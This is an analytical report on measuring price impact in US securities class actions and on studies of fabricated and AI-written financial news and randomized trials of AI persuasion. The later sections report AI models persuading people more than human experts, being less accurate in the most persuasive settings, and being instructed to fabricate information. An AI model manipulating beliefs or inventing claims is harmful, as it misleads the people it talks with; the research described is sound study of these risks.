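### Concho and Johnson & Johnson

A mismatch between some statements and the later correction can rule out claims based on those statements without preventing a court from certifying a class. In the Texas case against the oil producer Concho, the company rebutted the presumption of reliance for 29 statements, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Fifth Circuit Securities Litigation Quarterly* (2025). Each was either more generic than the later correction or about something different. The judge still certified a class in April 2025. The class includes people who bought Concho shares on the open market between February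 2018 and July 2019, according to *In re Concho Resources Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page from the investors' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow.

Three months later, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took a looser approach. Investors said Johnson & Johnson had falsely described its talc products as safe and free of asbestos. They identified six partial corrections in 2017 and 2018: two press releases from law firms, an article about trial testimony, a blog post, a $4.69 billion jury verdict and a Reuters investigation. Judge Shwartz found no mismatch between the corrections and the company's earlier statements because each correction contained information "relating to" asbestos in the talc, the company's commitment to safety or its possible liability.

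The share price fell nearly 10% after the Reuters investigation. The fall after the first press release was not statistically significant, and the fall after the verdict narrowly missed significance at the 95% level. The court treated neither result as proof that the news had no effect, which is reasonable because event studies often miss real effects.

Johnson & Johnson argued that the last fall in its stock price reflected damage to its reputation and a greater risk of lawsuits. The court replied that both were foreseeable results of exposing the alleged fraud. That reply addresses loss causation better than price impact, because a loss can be a foreseeable result of exposure without having been part of the inflation when investors bought. But the company had to show that none of the fall reflected the truth about asbestos, which would have been very hard.

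Judge Cindy Chung would have sent the case back because the trial judge had declined to decide whether several of the six items corrected anything. She seems right, because a test based on shared subject matter hardly distinguishes the Reuters report from a law firm's announcement that it represented women with ovarian cancer. The report directly contradicted the claim that the talc was free of asbestos, while the announcement is much weaker evidence of how the truth would have affected the price.

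### Zillow and Enovix

The property website Zillow began buying and reselling homes in 2018, using its own pricing algorithm. In August 2021 it told investors that better pricing models had helped it double its purchases in three months. In *Brief in Opposition*, Jaeger, the lead investor in the later lawsuit, instead attributes the increase to managers secretly adding up to 7% to the algorithm's prices under a scheme called Project Ketchup. The August statements did not noticeably move the share price.

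In October Zillow stopped buying homes, and analysts reported that it was trying to sell about two thirds of the homes it owned for less than it had paid. On 2 November it announced that it would close the home-buying business because it could not forecast prices accurately. Jaeger says Zillow had overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and wrote them down by $568 million, or roughly $32,000 each. Zillow's shares fell about 23.5% on the announcement.

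Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its request for a Supreme Court hearing, argues that this news corrected nothing. None of the announcements mentioned the manual price increases or the cuts to renovation work that Zillow had allegedly hidden. Seven earlier press and analyst reports had quantified its pricing problems, and the share price had not reacted. In August the company had not yet decided to close the business, so it could not have announced the closure then.

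The Ninth Circuit upheld certification of the class in September 2025, finding that Zillow's statements and the later news had "matched enough". Zillow had suggested that its models were working, and the news showed how badly they had failed. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The settlement still needed a judge's approval.

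Judge Susan Illston, a federal trial judge in California, reached the opposite result in April 2026 in a case against the battery maker Enovix. A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Denies Class Certification* (2026) explains that only one disputed passage remained. In an August 2021 letter, Enovix told shareholders that new manufacturing equipment had already undergone acceptance testing at the supplier's factory. The investors said the equipment had never passed this test. They did not dispute that the letter had failed to raise the share price.

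The investors relied on three later announcements about problems at Enovix's own plant. None revealed that the company had waived the test, and the investors did not show that the waiver had caused the problems. In November 2022 the chief executive admitted to the waiver and said that Enovix was still dealing with the consequences. This admission matched the letter, but the share price rose afterwards. Judge Illston refused to certify the class.

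The price rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If investors had already marked the shares down because of equipment trouble, learning the reason may have told them little. Other good news on the same day could also have offset a small fall. If a company reveals the consequences of a hidden fact first, and the fact itself much later, there may be no single day on which the share price moves in response to the truth.

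Judge Illston accepted that a correction can reveal only a consequence of the hidden fact. She distinguished Zillow's case by saying that its announcements had also revealed the hidden information itself. Whether they did depends on how broadly one describes that information. Zillow did not reveal that its managers were overriding the algorithm, but it did reveal that the algorithm could not forecast prices. If Enovix's hidden information were described just as broadly, as the fact that its equipment wasn't ready, the production problems might match it too.

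Analysts' commentary is a better reason to treat the cases differently. Jaeger points out that analysts had praised Zillow's improved models in August, and that in November several noted that the closure contradicted the company's earlier outlook. In Goldman's case, he says, no analyst had mentioned the statements. Analysts' silence proves little, but when they have cited a claim as a reason for optimism, correcting it is more likely to affect the price.

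### When a risk comes true

Many of the disputed cases are event-driven suits, which follow a setback such as an accident, a data breach or a failed product. Investors claim that the company's earlier reassurances hid the risk. Critics object that these suits treat a risk coming true as if it were the correction of a lie. In Zillow's example, a manufacturer says its output is normal but knows that supply problems might reduce it. The next quarter's profits disappoint and the shares fall. The fall shows how investors reacted to low profits rather than how they would have reacted to a warning.

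Some algebra shows how large the error can be. Suppose an event would cost *L* dollars a share. Investors think its probability is *p*, while the company knows it is *q*. Telling the truth would lower the price by (*q* − *p*)*L*. When the event happens, the price falls by (1 − *p*)*L*. The part of the fall that was inflation is therefore

(*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

If the event would cost $10 a share and investors think it has a 5% chance of happening, the results are as follows.

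| True probability | Inflation before the event | Fall when it happens | Inflation as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.50 | $9.50 | 5% |
| 20% | $1.50 | $9.50 | 16% |
| 50% | $4.50 | $9.50 | 47% |
| 100% | $9.50 | $9.50 | 100% |

The fall is the same in every row, so it can't be used to measure how much the company hid. It equals the inflation only if the event was already certain. If the true probability was 20%, damages based on the whole fall would be more than six times the correct amount.

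This probably applies to Zillow. An honest account of the pricing models in August would presumably have lowered the share price, but investors would have seen closure as only a possibility. The 23.5% fall in November therefore probably overstates the inflation, perhaps by a lot. The fall is still some evidence that the price was inflated, which was enough for certification. The critics' point matters mainly for damages, but most certified cases settle before anyone has to prove the amount.

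The events behind these suits change over time. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Litigation 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) shows that suits over data breaches have fallen markedly since 2021, while suits related to AI kept increasing in 2025.

### Whether the theory proves too much

Zillow's petition makes a strong case that a loose test makes certification nearly automatic. To survive a motion to dismiss, investors must already have plausibly connected a price fall to the alleged fraud. If judges then ask only whether the statement and the later news concern the same subject, almost every surviving case will pass. After any bad news, a lawyer can search the company's past statements for something reassuring on the subject. If the price did not react to the reassurance, that would normally help the defendant, but it does not weaken the investors' case because the lawyer can say that the reassurance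 kept the price inflated.

Investors also use the inflation-maintenance theory often. Zillow cites a count by the Second Circuit of 28 cases between 2014 and 2019 in which defendants tried to rebut the *Basic* presumption, and investors used the theory in 20 of them. Because a trial could cost a company billions, class certification puts heavy pressure on it to settle.

The main argument for the theory is that without it, a company could escape a class action by lying consistently. If a company reports false profits every quarter, always in line with expectations, its share price may never jump. If courts required a jump, that company could go on lying for years, while one that surprised the market with a single lie could face a class action. Investors would have overpaid in both cases. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Atlanta saw no reason for the law to treat prolonging an inflated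 price differently from creating one.

Jaeger adds that companies rarely admit to fraud in plain words. If a correction had to expressly negate the original statement, a company could avoid liability by keeping its admission vague. He notes that Zillow never publicly acknowledged the manual price increases.

Rulings since 2021 suggest that courts do not certify classes automatically. Jaeger counts 27 decisions on mismatch and says defendants got statements removed in nearly half. Two of the three later decisions that cited the Zillow rulings, including Enovix, also found a mismatch. These figures come from a party to the dispute, and they count partial wins. Concho, for example, had 29 statements removed but still faced a class action.

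A fairly strict test would not protect a company that reports false profits every quarter, because the truthful substitute is obviously the real profit figure, and a later restatement would closely match the false report. Vague statements and half-truths are harder, because a court or expert must decide what the honest version would have been before estimating its effect on the price. Goldman benefited from that difficulty, and a company that chooses its words carefully could too.

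## Price reactions to fabricated and AI-written news

In the Goldman case, the hardest problem was deciding what the bank would have said in an honest version of its statements. This problem doesn't arise with fabricated news, such as a report of an invented explosion, because the honest alternative is to publish no story. The but-for price is then the share price without the story, which an ordinary event study can estimate. The method is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the text, because the outcome is still a share price.

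An invented story also contains no true information about a company's value. The reaction to genuine news can mix a response to the facts with a response to their presentation, as with EntreMed. When the facts are invented, the correct response is zero, and any reaction beyond ordinary noise is an effect of the content. For this reason, *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) describes its approach as the "flip side" of the classic event study. Economists normally need a theory of what the news was worth to judge whether a price reacted correctly, but every theory predicts no reaction to news that was worth nothing.

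In practice, other influences on the price complicate the test. People who invent news often release it when a company is already attracting attention. A company that pays for false articles may issue real press releases in the same week. When investors discover the payments, they also learn something true about the managers, which can push the price below where it started.

### Paid articles about small companies

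In 2013 Galena Biopharma, an American drug developer, paid public-relations firms to arrange flattering articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where outside authors publish investment analysis. The authors did not disclose the payments. At least twelve articles appeared. Between the summer of 2013 and January 2014, the share price rose from about $2 to over $7. Galena raised $32.6 million by selling new stock in September 2013, and seven insiders sold shares for more than $16 million in January 2014. Journalists exposed the scheme in February and March 2014.

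Much of the evidence came from Rick Pearson, an industry whistle-blower who went undercover. Kogan and colleagues obtained 171 fake articles by 20 authors about 47 companies from his material and the SEC's investigation. They compared how the market responded to these articles and to non-fake articles on the same platform, controlling for recent company filings, press releases and trading volume.

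Over the three days from publication, abnormal trading volume was more than 50% higher after a fake article than after a non-fake one, and share-specific volatility was about 40% higher. Share prices of the smallest companies rose for months, then lost the whole gain within a year. Kogan and colleagues put the rise at 8% over six months in their introduction, but at up to 13% after about 60 days in their detailed results. They also give two figures for the net change after a year, −2.5% and −5%. Share prices of larger companies in the sample fell from the start.

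The volume result is probably more reliable than the price result, because six months is a very long event window. If a tiny company's abnormal returns have a daily standard deviation of 4%, the standard deviation over 126 trading days is about 45%. For the average of 47 unrelated companies it is about 6.5%, not much less than the 8% effect. Kogan and colleagues report statistically significant results for small companies, but 81% of the fake articles concerned health-care companies, whose shares tend to move together, so the sample contains fewer independent observations than companies.

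Two other features probably exaggerate the effect. The SEC tends to pursue cases in which the price moved a lot, as Kogan and colleagues acknowledge. The companies were also more likely to issue press releases and official filings in the same week as the fake articles. The regressions control for earlier announcements, but an honest press release issued two days after the article could still have caused some of the trading.

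By contrast, *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2018) describes another study of fake Seeking Alpha articles, which found no significant difference between the price reactions to the fakes and to a matched control sample, over short or long windows. The companies had an average market value of $41.3 million, so noise was again a serious problem, and the study could easily have missed a real effect. If the controls were genuine articles, which also move prices, the result could also mean that investors took the fakes as seriously as real analysis.

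Readers' comments suggest that they believed the fake articles. Kogan and colleagues found that the words "fake" and "fraud" were no more common under fake articles than under others, and that "wrong" and "not right" were less common.

When the scandal became public, investors reacted less to everything on these platforms. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), the published version of the study, reports that trading volume for small companies fell by 23.5%. The 2019 version compares the six months before the revelations with the six months after. The response to articles on Motley Fool, a rival site that was not part of the scandal, also fell, while the response to newspaper articles, press releases and official filings hardly changed. A general decline in trading would have reduced the response to those sources too, so distrust of investment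 websites is the more likely explanation. This harms honest authors and their readers, and an event study of the fake articles alone would miss it.

### False stories about large companies

Arcuri, Gandolfi and Russo (2023), in *Does fake news impact stock returns?*, studied false stories that came from outside the company. They searched the fact-checking websites Snopes, PolitiFact and Italy's Pagella Politica for false claims about listed companies. They dropped stories that coincided with earnings announcements or other major news, which left 149 stories from 2007 to 2019 about 77 companies in the United States and Europe. These companies were much larger than Galena, with a median market value of about $25 billion in 2019.

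The method was a standard event study with a market model estimated over 250 days. Over the day of publication and the next trading day, the average abnormal return was −1.09% for all stories and −1.77% for the 111 negative ones. For a $25 billion company, 1.77% is about $440 million. Readers can roughly calculate the margin of error for the negative stories from the reported test statistics.

| Window after a negative false story | Average abnormal return | Approximate 95% range |
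|---|---|---|
| Publication day and 1 day after | −1.77% | −3.0% to −0.5% |
| Up to 3 days after | −1.67% | −3.0% to −0.3% |
| Up to 5 days after | −1.12% | −2.5% to +0.3% |
| Up to 10 days after | −1.03% | −2.9% to +0.8% |

The immediate fall is fairly well established, but these data are consistent with anything from a full recovery to no recovery after ten days. *The Impact of Fraudulent False Information on Equity Values* found that fraudulent public information can affect returns and trading volume for at least two weeks, even after a credible source such as the SEC has denied it.

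Share prices rose by an average of 1.25% over the two days from publication of the 25 positive stories, but they had fallen by 4.0% over the previous five days. The stories can't have caused the earlier fall, because they hadn't been published yet. The fall may be noise, or people may invent good news about companies whose shares have just dropped. In the second case, some of the later rise could be an ordinary rebound. This is less of a concern for the negative stories, which had an insignificant abnormal return of −0.4% over the five days before publication.

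The sample also over-represents stories that spread widely, because fact-checkers have little reason to investigate a rumour that nobody repeats. The −1.77% is therefore an estimate for false stories that became prominent, and the average for all false stories about companies is presumably much closer to zero.

Arcuri and colleagues also describe a well-known accident from 2008, when a 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced and investors mistook it for news of a new bankruptcy. The shares lost more than 70% before the exchange halted trading. They rebounded after a denial but remained more than 10% below their starting price that day. The article was true when it first appeared, but by 2008 it should have had no effect on the price. The remaining loss is harder to explain. Some investors may have begun to worry about a real bankruptcy, and other news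 may have contributed.

### Finding fakes by their style

Because proven fakes are rare, Kogan and colleagues looked for more with a program that measures linguistic signs of deception, such as few self-references. They calibrated it on the 171 known fakes and 334 non-fake articles by the same authors, then applied it to more than 350,000 articles on Seeking Alpha and Motley Fool.

In the calibration sample, 17 of the 18 articles that the program labelled as fake were fake. Its labels would be less reliable on a real website, where far fewer articles are fake than the third in the sample. The program caught 10% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if 3% of 100,000 articles were fake, it would correctly flag about 300 and wrongly flag about 290, so about half the articles labelled "fake" would be genuine. Kogan and colleagues similarly estimate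 that the articles they label as fake have an average probability of 45% of being fake.

Mislabelling shrinks the measured effect. If fake articles raise trading volume by 50% more than others do, but only 45% of the labelled articles are fake, the measured difference should be roughly 0.45 × 50%, or 23%. Kogan and colleagues found a reliable difference in volume only for labelled articles about the smallest companies with many individual investors, and not for labelled articles overall. Either the proven fakes had unusually large effects, or the program labels a different kind of article from the proven fakes.

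Liu and Moss (2022) used the same program on 125,475 Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018 in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in December 2024. Of these articles, 3,139 counted as fake. Liu and Moss measured total trading volume over three days as a multiple of a normal day's volume, so an ordinary total would be 3. The average was 4.0 after fake articles and 3.8 after the others. Their volatility measure was 0.4 after fake articles and 0.2 after the others, which corresponds to typical daily abnormal movements of about 3.7% and 2.6%.

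Timing explains part of these differences. The number of fake articles peaked the day before a company announced its earnings and returned to normal within two days of the announcement. The number of other articles peaked the day after the announcement and stayed high for eight days. For an article published the day before, a three-day window includes the earnings announcement, which moves prices with or without a fake article. A simple comparison of averages therefore includes some of the effect of real news in the estimated effect of fake articles.

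Liu and Moss mainly studied where and when fakes appear. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of forecasts a company issued lowered the probability that an article about it was fake by 8%, and the same increase in the readability of its annual report lowered it by 10%. Market reactions to fakes also seemed weaker for companies that gave investors better information. This fits the idea that a falsehood does more damage when readers can't easily check it.

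In 2018, a pseudonymous author on Seeking Alpha alleged that Farmland Partners, a property company, might have made up "310% of 2017 earnings". The shares fell by over 40% in one day, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*. People behind the allegation had bet that the shares would fall. Farmland sued and won after three years in court (Liu and Moss). This example requires no classification software, and a fall of this size on a known date is strong evidence of price impact, much as Halliburton's 42% fall was.

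Generative AI may change how investors respond to deceptive writing. Ng, Ke and colleagues (*Market reactions to deceptive language in fake news*, 2026) trained a model to recognise the styles of human-written and AI-written fake financial news. They then scored real news articles about S&P 500 companies by how closely they resembled each style. Articles that resembled human-written fakes were associated with lower trading volume and smaller price movements, while those that resembled AI-written fakes were associated with higher volume and larger movements. Ng and colleagues see a risk that investors will fail to recognise AI-written deception.

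The result is suggestive at best, because the articles were not known to be false. The score measures style, which varies with subject. If news agencies use a smooth, formulaic style for takeovers and profit warnings, those articles may resemble AI-written fakes and also move prices a great deal without being deceptive. A better test would compare price reactions to the same false story written with and without that style, but releasing a false story into a live market would be unethical.

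In *Fake News and Market Volatility*, Abdollahi used a language model to separate fake news from real news and found that fake news affected volatility less and for a shorter time than real news did. He concludes that investors can tell the two apart. The finding is compatible with Galena's case, since investors may be able to judge news about the whole market well and still misjudge claims about a small drug company.

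### AI-written posts on investment forums

Peng and colleagues' study of two investment forums, Seeking Alpha and r/WallStreetBets, measures AI authorship directly. The later version, *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025), covers 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles and 64,848 WallStreetBets posts and comments from December 2022 to December 2024. Editors review every Seeking Alpha article, while WallStreetBets posts appear immediately, without review. Because the study isn't restricted to false content, it lacks the advantage of studying fabricated news, for which the correct price reaction is zero.

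The researchers detected AI text with GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a model wrote a passage. It relies partly on how predictable the wording is and how much that predictability varies. They tested it on 1,000 articles and posts from before ChatGPT's release and on AI-written imitations, and it classified 98% correctly. Real authors' text is harder to classify because many of them probably write a draft themselves and use AI to polish it.

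When AI text is rare, human-written posts make up a larger share of those the program flags as AI. The researchers cite error rates of at most 1% for human texts and 5% for AI texts of medium or greater length. At those rates, if 2% of posts are AI-written, about a third of the flagged posts would be human-written. If 7% are AI-written, the share on WallStreetBets at the end of 2024, about one in eight flagged posts would be human-written. On Seeking Alpha, the AI share peaked at 13.7% in late 2023 and fell to 3% by the end of 2024, after the site prohibited AI writing.

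On Seeking Alpha, strongly optimistic AI-written articles preceded an average share-price gain of 0.35% over the following week, with no later reversal. Readers also disagreed less in the comments. On WallStreetBets, AI posts preceded heavier trading and more volatility. Over the next five days, the odds that a share would have its best day in 21 trading days were 18% higher than average, and the odds that this jump would also be among the largest tenth in the market were 44% higher.

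Hirshleifer and colleagues call these results associations. An event study of the Farmland article can use a date on which something new happened to the company's shares. In their study, the writers chose when to use AI, and on WallStreetBets the probability that a post was AI-written was 44–55% higher after heavy buying by small investors. Shares that attract such buying are already more likely to jump, whether or not AI is used to write about them. Statistical controls can account for the buying that researchers observe, but not for an unobserved rumour that prompts people both to buy and to post.

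The but-for outcome is also unclear. Without AI, an author might have written the same opinion more slowly, written a worse post, or written nothing. Comparing AI posts with human posts doesn't reproduce any of these cases, because the two groups have different authors and subjects.

The results also depend on how the researchers analyse the data. In the July 2025 version, Peng and colleagues reported that AI content did not predict future returns on either site. The December version reported that the optimism of AI articles predicted returns on Seeking Alpha. The later analysis may well be better, but the two versions cover nearly the same period, so the 0.35% gain needs confirmation from new data.

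Sudden changes in access to AI would provide stronger evidence. Hirshleifer and colleagues mention research on ChatGPT outages, which found less informed trading while the service was down. An outage has a technical cause and a definite start, and is unlikely to coincide with news about a particular company. Seeking Alpha's ban could serve the same purpose. If AI articles helped investors, then after the ban the companies covered most by authors who used AI should have lost some of that benefit relative to other companies on the site.

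### The Pentagon image

On 22 May 2023, a Twitter account imitating Bloomberg posted a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. The account had a blue verification badge, which anyone could buy at the time. The picture was probably AI-generated, and there had been no explosion. Arcuri and colleagues report that the Dow Jones index fell 85 points for a few minutes and then recovered. The index was at about 33,300, so it fell 0.26%.

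Whether such a fall is unusual depends almost entirely on the event window. Suppose the index's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. A trading day contains 78 five-minute intervals, so the standard deviation over five minutes is 1% ÷ √78, or about 0.11%. The table compares the fall with ordinary movements over different periods. It also includes the April 2013 hoax in which hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported two explosions at the White House. Arcuri and colleagues cite an estimate that the S&P 500 lost more than $130 billion, or roughly 0.9% of its value at the time.

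| Event window | Ordinary standard deviation | Pentagon image (0.26%) | White House hoax (0.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 0.11% | 2.3 standard deviations | 8.0 |
| One hour | 0.39% | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| One day | 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A study of daily prices would detect no effect in either case, even if it used the day's lowest price. Most of the effect would have disappeared by the close.

Even the five-minute result for the Pentagon image is not overwhelming evidence by itself. If returns are normally distributed, a fall this large would occur by chance in about one interval in 90, or nearly once every trading day. The 85 points also measure the fall to the lowest price reached, and choosing that point after the fact makes a fall of this size more likely to appear by chance. But the market was probably calmer than the example assumes. With a daily standard deviation of 0.7%, the same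 fall would be 3.2 five-minute standard deviations, which would occur by chance only about once a month.

The timing of the two price moves makes the case much more convincing. Prices fell just after the picture spread and recovered once officials denied the story. If the rebound was as large and quick as the fall, the probability of both happening by chance in the right intervals is less than one in 5,000, even with the 1% standard deviation.

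Hetzner (2023), in *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff*, notes that investors were already nervous because Congress had not raised the debt ceiling. This may have made the reaction to the hoax larger, but it is a poor alternative explanation, since a denial from the Pentagon would not have relieved worries about government debt.

The picture therefore very probably moved the market, but AI's contribution is less certain. The 2013 hoax was a single sentence with no picture, and its effect was more than three times as large. It appeared to come from the Associated Press, a trusted source, which probably mattered more than any image could. If the but-for outcome is a false report with an ordinary edited photograph, or with no photograph, AI may have added little. An event study measures the combined effect of the image, the imitation of Bloomberg and the badge, and can't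 separate their contributions.

The temporary drop in market value does not measure the harm either. An investor who held shares throughout lost nothing, like the buyer in the *Dura* example. Someone who sold $10,000 worth of a fund tracking the Dow at the lowest point received about $26 too little, and the buyer gained that amount. The total loss to sellers is the price impact multiplied by the value of what they sold during those minutes, which was a tiny fraction of the $130 billion fall in market value in 2013.

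Headlines about hoaxes often leave out both this point and the choice of window. In November 2022, a fake Twitter account in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly promised free insulin. Arcuri and colleagues write that Lilly denied the news but that its shares had lost about $22 billion by the next day. The hoax is a doubtful cause of that fall because Lilly had already denied it and because so long a window leaves room for other news. Investors may also have reacted to the real public anger about insulin prices that the tweet revived.

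A false report can also turn out to be nearly right. On 7 April 2025, users of X spread a claim that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. The claim was apparently a misreading of a television interview with one of his advisers, with no sign that AI was involved. The S&P 500 rose by several per cent within minutes and lost the gain after the White House denied the report. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose 9.5%. The false report had a large price impact, but investors who bought on it and kept their shares made money, so any loss depended on when they sold.

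### Google's Bard demonstration

In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which its new chatbot, Bard, said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken such pictures almost twenty years earlier. On 8 February, as news of the mistake spread, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. In their headlines, many news outlets blamed the fall on the mistake.

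The fall was much larger than the one in May and lasted more than a few minutes, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of AI output because other news arrived at nearly the same time. Google gave a poorly received presentation in Paris that day, and the day before, Microsoft had introduced a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Investors would have had good reason to worry about competition in search even if Bard had made no mistake. Separating these causes is the disaggregation problem again, and it requires more than a daily price change. Minute-by-minute prices might help if reports of the mistake reached investors well before the presentation began.

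Even a perfect separation would measure a different kind of effect from the one in May, when investors sold because they believed something false. In February, if the mistake mattered at all, investors sold Alphabet shares because they had learned that Google's chatbot made errors its own staff had failed to catch, not because they believed the claim about the telescope. That reaction measures what the mistake cost the company that built the model, not the harm to people who believe a chatbot's false answers.

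## Experiments on AI persuasion

No market price reflects the change when people come to believe a chatbot's false answer, so persuasion researchers have to ask them what they believe. Much of this work builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a trial in which GPT-4 Turbo argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory and their evidence for it, and the model responded to that evidence. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that belief fell by an average of 20% across 2,190 believers, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false. Later trials used much the same method on politics, fundraising and falsehoods.

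### How a trial supplies the but-for outcome

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took part in several of the largest trials. In one of them, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants first rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each person to a persuader or to a control conversation with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rated the policy again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating among people assigned to a persuader minus the average in the control group.

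Like the treatment group, the control group answered the same question twice, had a chat they enjoyed or disliked, and were exposed to the same day's news. Their average final rating is therefore the but-for outcome, which an event study has to estimate from a market index.

Adjusting for the first rating removes noise, much as adjusting for the index does. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points and a correlation of 0.8 with first ratings. The adjustment cuts the noise to 28 × √(1 − 0.8²), or about 17 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the effect is 17 × √(2/1,000), or roughly 0.75 points, and the trial has 80% power to detect an effect of 2.1 points. With 10,000 in each group, it can detect an effect of 0.7 points. I made up these inputs, but the margins of error in the British study are about this size. An expert witness can't enlarge the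 sample this way, because Halliburton has only one return for 7 December 2001.

Randomisation keeps the groups comparable only if participants stay to the end. If people who find the model irritating quit before the final question, the model looks more persuasive than it is. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out of the British experiments after matching, and the rate differed between groups in two of the four experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders stayed above zero when the researchers recalculated it under pessimistic assumptions about who had left.

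Some trials have no neutral group. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans who talked with a model supporting Kamala Harris with others whose model supported Donald Trump. The pro-Harris group ended up 3.1 percentage points more likely than the pro-Trump group to say they would vote for Harris. Because participants were randomly assigned, that gap can be attributed to which model they talked with. Attributing the 2.1-point rise within the pro-Harris group to the conversations requires assuming that those people's answers would otherwise have stayed the same.

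### Results of the large trials

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They selected the best combinations using one part of the data and measured their effects on another, which avoids the upward bias that comes from selecting and measuring an effect with the same data.

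Lin and colleagues found smaller effects on presidential preference. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary, puts them at 2 to 3 points out of 100, compared with 10 or more for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Voters presumably had firmer views on Trump than on psychedelics. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) cites a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model, about four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, stated vote differed by 6 to 10 percentage points between people who heard opposite sides.

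All these figures compare AI persuasion with no persuasion. A campaign without AI might have hired people instead, so the 2026 British study also used human persuaders. They included randomly chosen crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's extra effect |
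|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

If a professional canvasser would have done the persuading but for the AI, more than half of the AI's effect would have happened anyway. The debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 short of the AI. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders and found three nominally ahead of the AI at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 16, so this is no evidence that any of them was better than the AI.

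### Taking a conversation apart

Disaggregation is easier in these experiments than in court because an experimenter can change one factor at a time. In the 2025 trials, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training had effects 3.5 points apart.

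Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This may still be compatible with the British data, where the advantage of conversation was only about 3 points, because a smaller trial can easily miss an effect of that size.

The AI in the 2026 study normally sent 294 words in under a second. The researchers also tested it at roughly a debater's pace, with about 55 words after a 92-second wait. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with the coached debaters. But the number of checkable claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12, so length, speed and claims changed together. Across 13 conditions, the number of claims strongly predicted the effect (*R*² = 0.89). That is a correlation between averages, and the researchers say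 they can't distinguish between several explanations for it with their data.

False claims are especially important for studying harm, and the most persuasive settings in 2025 were also less accurate. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it argued from information and 78% otherwise. This doesn't show that the false claims made it more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The test was unlikely to detect an effect from such a small increase, so we still don't know how much false claims contribute to persuasion.

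### Follow-ups as event windows

Over an event window of ten months, the standard deviation of Halliburton's abnormal returns would be about 25%, which would hide the effect of almost any single statement. A trial can still measure an effect after that long, because events in the meantime affect both groups and add noise without favouring either.

| Trial | Interval | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
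| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2 months | Effect still present |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 1 month | About one third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: humans | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3, or 3% to 26% of the original effect.

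These figures do not fit a constant rate of decay. If 39% of an effect remained each month, practically nothing would be left after ten months. Either opinions fall back quickly and then settle a little above where they started, or the trials differ too much to compare. A single follow-up per trial cannot show which explanation is right, but two or three at intervals fixed in advance could.

The right interval between exposure and measurement depends on when people act. For a vote, the belief on election day matters. A belief that lasts an hour can harm someone who orders a chemical online the same evening. In the British study's charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later, but that did not undo the donations people had already made.

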